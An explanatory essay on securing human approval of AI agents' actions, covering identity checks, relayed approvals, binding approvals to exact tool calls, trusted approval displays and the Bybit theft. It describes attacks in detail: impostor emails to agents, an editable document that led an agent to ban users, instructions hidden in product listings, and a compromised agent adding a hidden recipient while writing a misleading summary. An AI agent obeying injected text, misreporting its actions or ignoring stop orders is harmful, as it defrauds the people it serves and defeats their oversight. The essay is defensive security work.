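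Checking through the suspect channel does not count as a call-back, as another case from Shapira and colleagues illustrates. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, and claimed to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts and that the agents should ignore him. The story was false and both agents refused, which was the right outcome. But they settled the matter by asking Andy's Discord account, and the reply, "I am still me, your creator," is what a thief in control of the account would also have said.

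The agents then compared their conclusions and took their agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same account. Two human approvers can make the same mistake. If a company requires two people to approve a payment and both verify it by messaging the same colleague in the same chat, an attacker who steals that colleague's account can fool them both.

The researcher also offered photographs and answers to personal questions as proof. Doug replied that these were "authentication methods you control". That reasoning is sound, but it would also have shut out a real owner whose account someone had stolen. The solution is to agree on a second way to confirm identity before anyone's identity is in doubt.

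Some people use a shared memory as the second route. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call in a convincing imitation of the chief executive's voice. When he asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days before, the caller hung up. This method is less reliable in a company with agents, because an agent that can read the executive's messages may well find the title there.

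### When an agent reports that the owner agreed

Approvals increasingly reach an agent through another agent. Suppose an invoice agent writes to a payment agent, "The finance manager has approved this payment." She may have approved it, but the invoice agent may also have misread one of her remarks or repeated a line that a fraudster hid in the invoice. Even if the message carries a valid signature, the payment agent can verify only that the invoice agent sent it, not that the manager approved the payment.

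Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written largely by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Everything else that enters a conversation, such as documents, search results and tool results, is a "conversational input". Claude is meant to treat instructions in these inputs as information, not as commands.

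The text applies this to groups of agents. When one instance of Claude directs others as its subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back is conversational input. If a subagent reports that the owner agreed, the directing agent should therefore treat the message as evidence that an approval may exist, not as the approval itself.

The rule gives less protection when an approval passes down from a directing agent to a subagent. The directing agent is the subagent's principal, so the subagent has some reason to go along when it is told "the owner agreed." If a prompt injection has misled the directing agent, the error can pass to every agent beneath it with a principal's authority. The constitution says that Claude may refuse harmful instructions from a principal, but a subagent would have trouble telling a payment to the wrong account from any other payment.

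Anthropic also says that if text in a user's message claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, and nothing verifies the claim, Claude should be wary of trusting the text more than it would trust the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, since it would follow that request from the user anyway.

The company expects to add more detailed guidance for settings with several agents. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the document "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". That criticism is too strong, given the rule on subagents, but the rule was plainly not written with chains of approvals in mind.

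OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has a similar rule. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and a model should treat instructions in them as information. A developer or user can explicitly delegate authority to such a source, which is useful but risky. A developer who writes "follow the coordinator's decisions" in an agent's instructions, perhaps only to save time, gives the coordinator's reports the same authority as the owner's approvals.

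Documents, like agents, can relay a false permission. Shapira and colleagues describe another case in which someone who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write rules for the Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the other person could still edit the document. Later additions included a special day on which agents could send emails on request "without permission required", and a table of people to ban. Ash removed the listed people from the server. A ticket marked "approved by finance" poses the same problem if anyone in the company can edit it.

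One modest improvement is to label such claims. In the approval request that Kodathala and colleagues designed, the gateway shows where the agent says the task came from, such as the user, followed by the words "asserted by the agent, not verified", so the person reading it knows which part to doubt.

A better solution is to pass along the approval itself. If the finance manager signs with a passkey on her phone, any number of agents can carry the signature to the gateway. Dishonest agents cannot forge her signature, but they could still try to attach it to a different payment, which the gateway has to prevent by other means.

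### Training a model to doubt or checking outside it

Developers can apply these rules by training a model to distrust doubtful approvals, or a gateway can enforce them by rejecting such approvals regardless of the model's output.

Training helps to some extent. Shapira and colleagues report that an agent refused more than 14 variations of a message with false administrator tags, remarking that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Doug and Mira noticed that the email from the supposed Andy was urgent and asked them to distrust an established contact, which no simple rule about identifiers would have detected. A model's ability to detect suspicious messages is also the only protection at the many companies that currently lack a gateway.

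But such a model has to be right every time, and an impostor can keep trying. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". As InfoQ (2026) summarizes the company's position, training and instructions can influence what a model does, while the environment sets the hard limit on what an agent can reach. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told the full authorization policy, whereas a check outside the agent rejected the wrong approvals. Haiku 4.5 is a small model more than a year old, and stronger ones may follow such a policy better. Ash's behavior is more worrying, because the same agent passed the test in one channel and failed it in the next.

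Code is not always more reliable than a model. The 13 OpenClaw flaws that let impostors in were in ordinary code, which failed more consistently than Ash did because it accepted the wrong name every time. The advantage of code is that someone can find the faulty comparison, delete it and write a test that fails if it comes back, which nobody can do for a model's judgment of a stranger's tone.

Anthropic's own criteria support the same conclusion. The company generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but Askell and Carlsmith say rules make more sense when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment gives people an incentive to manipulate the model. A large payment approved over chat meets all three conditions. The constitution is about rules for the model, but the argument applies at least as strongly to rules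 the model cannot override.

The two approaches can also work together. *FORK* (2026) describes a guardrail, a separate model that approves or rejects an agent's next step. The guardrail receives each piece of text with a label for the channel it came through. Text labeled "verified" is the authenticated user's own words, captured before anything could edit them. Text without that label "carries no authority on its own". If the software attaches the labels correctly, the guardrail doesn't have to guess who was speaking, though it can still misjudge what the user wanted. A company could also have the gateway discard every unverified approval before any model sees it.

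An order to stop needs less proof of who sent it than an approval does. Anthropic advises being warier of requests that unlock something than of requests for caution, which suggests that a gateway could accept "stop" from a text message, an unverified Slack account or a relayed report, but accept "approve" only from the manager's phone. A stop that worked from anywhere would have helped Summer Yue, who typed order after order while OpenClaw deleted her mail. The drawback is that a prankster could hold up the payroll. A company can limit the damage by having an unverified stop pause the action until the approver confirms or lifts it, and by exempting actions that are dangerous to interrupt.

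## Tying an approval to one exact action

A payment can go to the wrong account even if the right person approves it over a channel the agent can't reach. Suppose the finance manager approves a payment of 4,800 euros to the supplier, and the gateway records only that she said yes. The agent could then change the account number before the payment goes out, which security researchers call substitution, or use the same approval to pay twice, which they call replay.

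Binding limits an approval to one exact action and one use. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets an agent use passwords and keys without holding them. Under its definition, an approval must not lead to any operation "semantically distinct" from the approved one. This allows differences of form, so two requests that differ only in the spacing of an account number should count as the same action.

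### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Banks faced substitution long before agents existed. Malware on a customer's computer could change the payee after she entered a valid code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this with dynamic linking, which ties the code that authenticates an online payment to that payment. Under Article 5, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, the bank may accept it only for the amount and payee she agreed to, and any change to either invalidates it. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once. Some payments, such as small ones, can be exempt.

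The rule covers the payee and the amount, which is enough for many payments but not for agents in general. A tool call that deletes a folder has neither. When an agent emails a contract, the attachment matters as much as the recipient. Even for payments, when the manager releases a batch of invoices together, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but the rule as worded doesn't require it to fix how much each payee gets.

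The regulation is also designed for payments that the payer initiates, so she already has an amount and a payee in mind when the code arrives. Yu and colleagues call such payment confirmations the closest precedent for approving an agent's actions, but note that these confirmations rely on the user dealing directly with a trusted program. If an agent prepared the payment, the manager may first see the account number on the approval screen.

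A code can satisfy the rule without covering the whole account number. Some hardware tokens accept only digits, but international account numbers (IBANs) also contain letters, so someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a code could cover the digits alone. The EBA's answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, allows a code that covers a meaningful part of the number, or none of it, as long as the bank meets the requirements of Article 5 some other way, such as by keeping its own record of which payment it issued the code for. Without such a record, a code computed from the last four digits would still be valid after someone changed the others.

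The EU is preparing a new Payment Services Regulation, but it was not yet law in early November 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament's second reading, the signature and publication were still to come. According to Finologee, a software vendor, the regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months after that. The 2018 rules will therefore probably apply until at least autumn 2028.

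### How a signature covers a whole tool call

ASU, the reference design that Kodathala and colleagues built, extends dynamic linking from two details to the entire tool call. With the invoice, it works like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway to pay. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and one way of writing each value. It adds who the call is for, which agent and session it came from, and when the request expires. It leaves out any explanation the agent wrote.
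2. The gateway runs this text through SHA-256, a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a digest of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that share one.
3. The gateway stores the call and creates a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. It combines the digest, the nonce and an identifier for this approval into a challenge. The agent receives only the identifier.
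4. The manager's phone fetches the request directly from the gateway and shows her the payment. If she agrees, she unlocks the phone, and her passkey signs the challenge.
5. The gateway checks the signature against her public key.
6. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call it stored in the third step.

The gateway has to check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in a single indivisible operation. Otherwise two requests arriving at the same moment might both pass the check, and the supplier would be paid twice, for a total of 9,600 euros. If the gateway crashes just after marking the approval, the payment may not go out and the manager may have to approve it again, which is usually less trouble than recovering a duplicate payment.

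The computation takes no noticeable time. On a laptop, the gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that required approval and about as long to verify the signature, not counting network delays or the time a person takes to decide.

### One changed digit

Suppose the manager signed a payment to an account ending in 4417, and the agent now tries to pay one ending in 4418. The two calls differ by one character, but about half of the 256 bits in their digests will differ.

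If the agent sends the changed call with the old identifier, the gateway compares the digests, reports a mismatch and pays nothing. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway uses its stored copy and pays the account ending in 4417. Copying the manager's signature onto a new request also fails, because the signature doesn't match the new challenge. The agent can still submit the changed payment as a new request, but the manager would have to approve it separately.

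The check digits in an IBAN catch most typing errors, but they don't prevent substitution because a fraudster's account number is valid too. Binding has a similar limit, because if the number was wrong when the agent first submitted the call, the manager's signature covers the wrong number and the gateway sends the money to that account.

### Writing the same action in only one way

The standard form takes the most care to get right. Harmless differences in spelling invalidate genuine approvals if it is too strict, and the gateway can mistake two different actions for the same one if it is too loose. ASU converts email addresses to lower case, writes file paths out in full and stores a command as a list of separate words, so that spaces and quotation marks can't change its meaning later.

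ASU also rejects any call with a field it doesn't recognize. In one of the attacks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the agent adds a second recipient in a field that a check might overlook, such as a blind copy on an email. In another, it supplies two amounts, 10,000 and minus 10,000, so a program that adds them gets zero. ASU therefore allows only one amount per call and never adds amounts.

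ASU labels each part of the challenge so that different challenges don't produce the same text. If the gateway joined the parts without labels, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would give the same text as identifier 123 with nonce 45, and one signature would be valid for both.

A digest also can't protect information that the call only refers to. If the call reads "pay invoice 2071 to the supplier's account on file", the manager's signature covers only those words. An agent that can edit the supplier's record can still change the account after she signs. Files have the same problem, because a path may be a symbolic link, a pointer that someone can redirect to another file. The gateway should look up these references before it computes the digest, so that the signed text contains the actual account number or file.

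### Signatures that leave something out

Cryptocurrency payments show that a strong signature can still cover too little. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. The program that manages the token, called a contract, checks only the details the user's wallet signed, and no bank checks the payment against the user's instructions.

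In the most common payment arrangement that You et al. found, the wallet signs the payer, the payee, the amount, the period of validity and a random nonce, but not the order. If a shop has two open orders at the same price, someone who handles the payment can claim it for the wrong one. You et al. ran this attack on local copies of the deployed token code, and it worked in all 300 trials. They then replaced the random nonce with a hash of the purchase terms, which let the merchant check which order the signature belonged to, and the attack failed in all 300 trials.

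Another kind of signature leaves out the payee. It authorizes a named program to spend up to a limit, and the program can send the money to anyone. In a sample of 26,653 payments that had gone through, 98.7 percent used a method that lets anyone who obtains the signature submit the payment. That method's signature includes the payee and amount, so a thief couldn't redirect the money. These figures cover only what the signatures permit and don't show how often anyone has abused them.

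### What each channel can bind

The channels in this comparison differ in how much of the action the answer itself identifies:

| Answer | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| "Yes" in a chat | Nothing |
| Plain push approval | Nothing about the action |
| Plain one-time code | Nothing about the action, though it works only once |
| Button in Slack or link in an email | At most the number of a request |
| Code computed from transaction data | The details used in the computation, such as the amount and part of the account number |
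| Passkey signature for a login or session | That the owner unlocked the device, but not for which action |
| Passkey signature over a digest | Everything that went into the digest |

A passkey therefore doesn't guarantee that an approval is tied to one exact action. If the manager signs a challenge that means only "continue this session", the agent can use her approval for any payment in the session, however secure her phone is.

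A weak answer can also be part of a bound approval if the gateway does the binding. When the manager presses a button in Slack for request 58, the gateway can look up the call it stored under that number, execute exactly that call and close the request. In their experiments, Kodathala and colleagues bound the confirmation on the agent's own computer this way, without a signature. A typed yes is harder to bind because it doesn't identify a request, so if two are open, it could apply to either.

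A company that can rely on its own gateway may need only such a record. It needs the signature when it has to prove the approval to an outsider, such as a bank, or when the approval passes through other agents.

### Substitution and replay in tests

The scripted trials of the nine approval designs included four attacks that begin after approval: changing the details of the call, reusing an approval, extending a standing approval to a new recipient, and redirecting a symbolic link. All four succeeded every time against the design in which the manager signs for a session with a passkey, and none succeeded against ASU.

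Changing the call and redirecting the link also worked every time against one-time codes. Such a code limits how often the attacker can act, but he can still choose the action. Changing the call, replaying an approval and redirecting the link all failed against every design in which the gateway tied the approval to the call.

Each attack ran only 20 times per design with the main simulated approver, but more runs probably wouldn't have changed the results, which follow from the designs. A gateway can't detect a substitution if it never compares the approved call with the executed one, and no substitution is possible if the gateway executes only its stored copy. The researchers also used Tamarin, a program for checking protocols, to verify that ASU executes at most one action per approval. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, that guarantee failed, but the others they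 checked still held.

### How often agent software binds approvals

Many developers will use the approval step that comes with their runtime, so Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes to see whether those steps tie an approval to one exact action. They wrote a test program for each of nine, with a stand-in for the language model so that the model's answers wouldn't affect the outcome, and reviewed the released code of the tenth. They could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms.

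A mechanism passed if neither the party that resumes the paused agent nor someone able to edit its saved data could change the approved call. Changes by the approver did not count against it. Three mechanisms passed, one partly passed (it did not withstand edits to the saved data), and four failed. In those four, something other than the approver could change the action between approval and execution, although the researchers rated one failure as minor. The mechanisms that passed used ordinary techniques. One, for example, ties each approval to a fixed set of details and rejects a resumed run if those details have changed.

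Two of the seven mechanisms the researchers could measure passed the single-use test because they request new approval before every call. The other five accepted an approval only once during normal operation, but executed the action twice if someone restored the agent to an earlier saved state and resumed it. The approval had no nonce or expiry of its own, so restoring the old state also restored the unused approval. Even without an attacker, a company that restores its invoice agent from a backup after a crash might pay the supplier twice.

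In one runtime, substitution still worked in the newest release tested, although an earlier report had listed only older versions as affected. That release fixed the simplest form of replay, but restoring an earlier state still caused the action to run a second time.

The audit covers only the default building blocks. A team can add what is missing by storing the call separately, giving each approval a nonce, and letting only a trusted service resume the agent. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so the numbers don't measure how those products behave.

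### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Some newer designs tie each approval to an exact action from the start. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by shopping agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. AP2 records a user's authorization in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorized the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment side that the user authorized the payment.

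When the finance manager's agent orders an office chair while she is present, the agent assembles a cart. The merchant signs a description of the final checkout, and both mandates include a hash of that signed description. AP2's "trusted surface", a program that isn't driven by a language model, then shows the manager what she is authorizing and obtains her consent. The payment side and the merchant each check the mandate meant for them before the purchase goes through. If the agent tries to use the payment mandate for a different chair, or for the same chair at another price, the hash doesn't match and the check fails.

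AP2 accepts a mandate signed with either the manager's own key or a key held by a trusted provider of the agent. In the second case, the merchant has to rely on the provider's word that she consented. AP2 also allows a kind of standing approval, in which she approves limits in advance and the agent signs each purchase with its own key while she is away.

AP2's reference software rejected all the binding attacks that Kodathala and colleagues ran on it. The software stores the amount as a single whole number, so there is no second amount to cancel it out, and it recognizes payees by an identifier instead of a display name. Earlier researchers had found ways to reuse mandates in version 0.1, and Google added defenses against replay in version 0.2.

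### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's design, described in ADR 0030, covers agents' actions in general. Microsoft accepted the document in June 2026 as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit hashes the whole action in a standard form, uses up each approval when the action runs, and blocks the action if any check fails. It doesn't accept a language model's output where the rules require a person's approval. In their tests, changing the action after approval or adding an extra field caused a mismatch. They judged Microsoft's design the strongest outside design they tested.

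They found one flaw in the toolkit's standard form. It writes decimal numbers the way Python does, which can differ from the published standard. One program may write 4800.0 where another writes 4800, so their digests differ. Three of the five decimal numbers they tried would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. The mismatch can block a genuine approval but doesn't let a false one through.

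ADR 0030 can ensure that the approved payment is the one that runs. However, it does not require the approver to sign the action, so it doesn't give the company a signature from the manager to show the bank. It also leaves the company responsible for keeping the approval off the agent's computer.

### A valid signature on an unintended purchase

Aviv and colleagues object that valid signatures on AP2's mandates do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The signatures protect the purchase details only once they are signed. Before that, the agent reads product descriptions, exchanges messages with merchants' agents and receives tool results, and an attacker can manipulate any of these. The user may then sign a genuine mandate for something she never meant to buy.

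This could easily happen with AP2. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes how, in the protocol's earlier version, merchants control all the text in the product entries they send to the agent. The agent ranks the entries and builds a cart from the top ones. A merchant who hides an instruction in a description may be able to move his own product to the top, and every later signature will still be valid.

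Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one kind of installation. They demonstrated all eight with five attacks on their own test system, because no complete public installation existed. This shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) agrees that mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain but don't show that the cart matched the user's request. Also recording the request in a mandate would only partly solve this. When a user sets limits for purchases made in her absence, the agent drafts the limits and she approves them. If the agent misunderstood her, or an attacker influenced the agent, the merchant will check the purchase against the wrong limits.

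The objection is correct, but binding is still useful. It prevents an attacker from altering a payment after the manager has carefully checked and approved it. He has to put the false details in front of her before she approves, which gives her a chance to notice them.

A company shouldn't treat a valid signature as proof that the manager made the right decision, or even an informed one. If a fraudster sent the 4,800-euro invoice and the agent copied his account number correctly, binding the approval to that payment ensures that he receives exactly 4,800 euros, once. The signature may then count against the manager in a dispute, because it shows that her phone approved his account number.

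## What the approver is shown

When the finance manager approves a payment, she reads a description on a screen and her phone signs data she cannot read. Binding ensures that the signed payment is the one that runs, but not that the description matched it. Her signature can therefore be valid for a different payment from the one she read about.

### What you see is what you sign

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the signing-software company Cryptomathic named this requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998, while working on legally binding digital signatures for European projects. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the text on the signer's screen must be authentic, and she must be unable to sign a document that someone has tampered with. EncycloReader, an online reference work, defines the requirement more strictly. It must be impossible to change the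 meaning of a signed message, by accident or on purpose, and the document must not hide content that appears only after signing.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits she signs. Instead, a program shows her one of several possible representations of them. Josang and Alfayyadh add in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature is only as secure as the computer that handles it, however strong the cryptography. If someone has tampered with the computer, the signer may be held liable for a document she never agreed to.

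A weaker version of the requirement is still useful. The description of an agent's action should come from a trusted display, meaning software that the attacker doesn't control and that generates the description from the same data the key signs.

### Why a passkey is not enough

A passkey alone doesn't meet this requirement. The manager's phone signs a challenge that stands for the payment, but it doesn't display the payee or the amount. Those appear on a web page, and the phone can't check that the page is correct.

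If two payments are waiting for approval, a dishonest page could show the approver the 4,800 euros for the supplier while sending her phone the challenge for the other payment. Tamarin found this attack when Kodathala and colleagues stopped assuming an honest page in their mathematical model. The guarantee that her key had signed the other payment still held, so the company could prove that her phone had approved it but not that she had seen it.

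In their design, the gateway serves the page, so a compromised agent cannot alter it, but someone who breaks into the gateway's web server might. Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) likewise warns that passkeys don't help if the machine that displays the request is compromised. Ledger stands to gain from this argument because it sells signing devices with their own screens, but the theft it describes supports the argument.

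### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit with a transaction that Bybit's staff had approved. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after three people signed. The signers reviewed each transaction on the web page of a service called Safe and then signed it with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a key and has its own screen. That day they meant to make a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet.

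The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the code of Safe's web page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of the security company Sygnia. Sygnia found the altered code on every computer that Bybit's staff had used to start or sign the transaction, and no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

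Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed how the code worked:

1. It checked whether the transaction involved Bybit's wallet and signers. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer wanted to make.
3. It put a different instruction in its place and sent that to the signer's wallet for a signature.
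4. It then restored the saved transfer and attached the new signature to it, so that the next signer would again see the intended transfer.

The substitute instruction told Bybit's wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, to run code from the attackers' program with the wallet's authority, which programmers call a delegatecall. The attackers had named their function "transfer", but all it did was overwrite the address where the wallet looks up its code. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they emptied it. Two minutes after the malicious transaction, they restored the clean version of Safe's page.

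The evidence about what the signers saw on the web page is fairly consistent. Rivas and his co-authors infer from the code that the page showed the intended transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said the same in a livestream two hours after the theft. According to a summary by CertiK, a security company, he said the page showed the correct address and details and really was Safe's site. He also said he hadn't checked the data on his Ledger device before he signed.

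It is less certain what the hardware wallets displayed. Rivas and his co-authors didn't know how the signers had set up their devices. Depending on the setup, they write, a device would have either listed the fields of the message or asked for a signature without showing them. Marc (2026), in *What Blind Signing Actually Means*, writes that each Ledger showed only a hash. He co-founded Candide, which offers a tool for checking such transactions.

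A full list of fields might not have prevented the theft either. The recipient was an unfamiliar address, and the operation type field contained a 1 instead of a 0. The rest decoded to a call named "transfer", which the signers would have expected. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field that January, so a signer who noticed it could have thought it was normal.

Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved the messages without carefully checking them. Marc replies, more accurately, that they were careful but had nothing reliable to check against. But a check did exist. The substitute's hash differed from the intended transfer's, so a signer who computed the expected hash on another computer could have noticed. Before the theft, Safe had published instructions for checking hashes, but few people would follow them for a routine transfer.

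Requiring three signatures made no difference, because all three people relied on the same falsified page. CertiK cites the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024 as an earlier warning. The attackers made Safe's page show legitimate data on infected computers, and simulating the transaction beforehand did not reveal the problem.

### What wallet makers changed

Safe's server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match it. This would have caught the mismatch the attackers' code created in its last step. But attackers who control the page could still send the server the malicious transaction with its matching signature and change only what people see.

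In its current instructions, updated in April 2026, Safe asks signers to compare each field on the hardware wallet with the web page. It tells them to expect a 0 for the operation type and to consult a technical person if they see a 1. Safe also recommends comparing the hashes shown on its own page, a simulation service and the device. Marc objects that a decoder or simulator repeats the attacker's version if the user copies the data from a compromised page. OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview*, a tool built in response to Bybit and similar thefts, calculates the hashes from details that the user types in or fetches from Safe's service. Typing them in is the stronger check, as long as the details come from a source other than the suspect page.

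A larger change aims to make the device's own screen readable. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026) explains that a screen nobody can tamper with is little use if it displays raw data. In 2025 the company released ERC-7730, a standard format for files that tell a wallet how to describe a program's functions in ordinary language, such as "swap" along with the assets and amounts. A second version followed in May 2026, and Ledger handed the registry of these files to the Ethereum Foundation. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) named "What You See Is What You Sign" as its goal. The Cryptonomist (2026) lists Ledger, Trezor and MetaMask among the first supporters.

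The wallet now depends on whoever wrote the description. Unchained reports that anyone can submit a description file, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. In a case like Bybit's, the attackers' new program would presumably have had no trusted description. The device could then have warned the signers, but they would still have had to heed the warning and refuse to sign.

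Even an accurate description may not be enough, because the result of a transaction can depend on what else happens on the blockchain. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation said it was exploring "transaction assertions", conditions on the final outcome that the network itself would enforce.

### An email with a second recipient

The Bybit attackers had to break into a software company before they could falsify what approvers saw, but an agent that writes its own approval requests can falsify them without breaking into anything.

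Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to the boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to the attacker's address. In its summary, the agent names the boss as a recipient and gives the correct file name and subject. All of this is true, but the agent omits the second recipient.

The gateway builds the trusted display from the tool call, with both addresses in the title and a note that there are two recipients. The agent's sentence appears at the bottom in a box marked as untrusted. The researchers showed each version to 15 language models acting as approvers, along with the user's original request. All 15 approved the email when shown only the summary and refused it when shown the trusted display. One model approved the email based on the summary because the action "matches the user's request exactly", then refused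 it when shown the blind copy.

No people took part in the study, so the results don't show how often a busy manager would spot the second address.

### How much a trusted display helped

The email was one of 23 attacks that the 15 models judged. They caught 30 percent of the attacks when shown the agent's summaries and 98 percent when shown the trusted display. Every model did better with the display, and the weakest caught 90 percent.

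When the models saw only the agent's summary, they never caught a hidden recipient, a forged description or a command buried in blank space, because the summary contained no trace of the attack. They caught 96 percent of web addresses with a look-alike letter, since the summary repeated the address. They would presumably have caught fewer if the agent had left it out. With the trusted display, the models did worst on visible changes such as a look-alike domain or an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88 percent of these and sometimes accepted a wrong value because it looked plausible. The supplier's new account number would be this kind of visible change.

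The models also refused more harmless requests, 16 percent with the trusted display compared with none with a summary. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text that only the trusted display showed. Several models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report, which was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2 percent. The flaw can't explain the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would still have caught 92 percent of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

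In a separate test, the researchers used the 609 combinations of tasks and planted instructions from AgentDojo. The agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the one the user wanted. When a simulated approver compared every detail of the agent's summary with the task, 54 percent of these attacks got through. When it saw the trusted display instead, 3 percent did, all of them actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. With one-time codes, 54 percent still got through because the approver had to rely on the agent's description.

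Showing only part of the action also let more attacks succeed. When the display showed only the payee and the amount, the details that European payment law requires, 20 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6 percent for the full display. In this comparison, the agent described its actions honestly, and the simulated approver overlooked differences at rates the researchers had chosen. The extra attacks succeeded because the display left out an email's text, subject or additional recipient.

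### An approver who believes the agent

The improvement disappears if the approver relies on the agent's text. A simulated approver that always believed the agent's text let 54 percent of the AgentDojo attacks through with either display, because the trusted display also included the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5 percent.

The language models didn't have this weakness. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. People may be more inclined to read one fluent sentence than a list of fields, so the result for models is a poor reason to keep the explanation on a manager's screen. For a large payment, it seems safer to replace the explanation with a link to the invoice, which may also be fraudulent but which the agent hasn't rewritten.

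### A button labeled "Save draft"

A tool call can itself be misleading when an agent operates a web browser. The call may specify only a click on a certain button, and whoever built the web page chose the button's label. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a page with a "Save draft" button that sends 5,000 to a stranger. In an ordinary confirmation, the user is asked to approve "Save draft". The attacker chose that label to describe the action, as the attacker at Bybit did with the function name "transfer".

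Before the click, their system reads the form that the button would submit, including hidden fields, and extracts the recipient, the amount and the site that would receive the data. It shows these in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter, and marks any recipient or amount that the user's instruction didn't mention. The agent's language model doesn't write any of the display. When the browser sends the form, the system checks the recipient and the amount again in case the page has changed them.

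They tested it on 24 scenarios that included attacks and legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded in 68 to 100 percent of cases without the system, depending on the language model, and in none with it. The confirmation blocked no legitimate task. As in the other study, software made the user's decisions. The system also has to infer from a form what the website will do, which is harder than reading a payment call with a field for the account number.

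### Rules for a usable display

The display that Kodathala and colleagues built follows rules that each answer a particular attack, and their results suggest one more about content:

- List every recipient, account, web address and file in the title, even if the agent put it in an obscure field. Mark any recipient that is new. In the invoice case, the manager would see that the company has never paid this account.
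- Make hidden characters visible. In one attack, the agent placed 3,000 blank characters before a command that downloads and runs a program, which pushed the command off the screen. The display replaces the blanks with a count, shortens long values with a button to expand them, and warns that it has done so.
- Flag any command that contains program code of its own, since its name reveals little about what it will do.
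- Keep names that the agent chose apart from the display's own labels. Otherwise the agent can call a field "Verified by client" and give it any value.
- Make sure that two different actions never look the same.
- Label the agent's explanation as untrusted, and keep it closed until the approver asks for it.
- Show messages and attachments in the form the approver expects, so that she doesn't refuse a harmless request or get used to ignoring odd text.

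Existing software often breaks these rules. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's server send the user a question. When Kodathala and colleagues tested its software kit, the kit passed on 400 blank characters unchanged. In another test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions, and both went through after the user said yes. Under the standard, developers are supposed to handle sensitive requests another way. The sample approval screen in Google's AP2 shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. Two merchants can therefore look the same to the user. OpenClaw's approval prompt for commands does better because it reveals invisible characters and limits the length of the text.

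### What each channel can show

A gateway can follow these rules only if the channel has room for the result and shows it unaltered.

| Channel | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | Payee, amount and account number in a line or two | No room for long content or attachments |
| Card in workplace chat | Most fields, with buttons and a link to the rest | If the agent can post or edit the card, it is only an agent-written summary |
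| Watch | Payee and amount | Hides nearly everything else |
| Phone page | The whole action, with warnings and sections that expand | The approver has to trust the page, because her passkey doesn't display what it signs |
| Token with its own screen | A few details that the computer can't alter | Complicated actions may appear as an unreadable hash |

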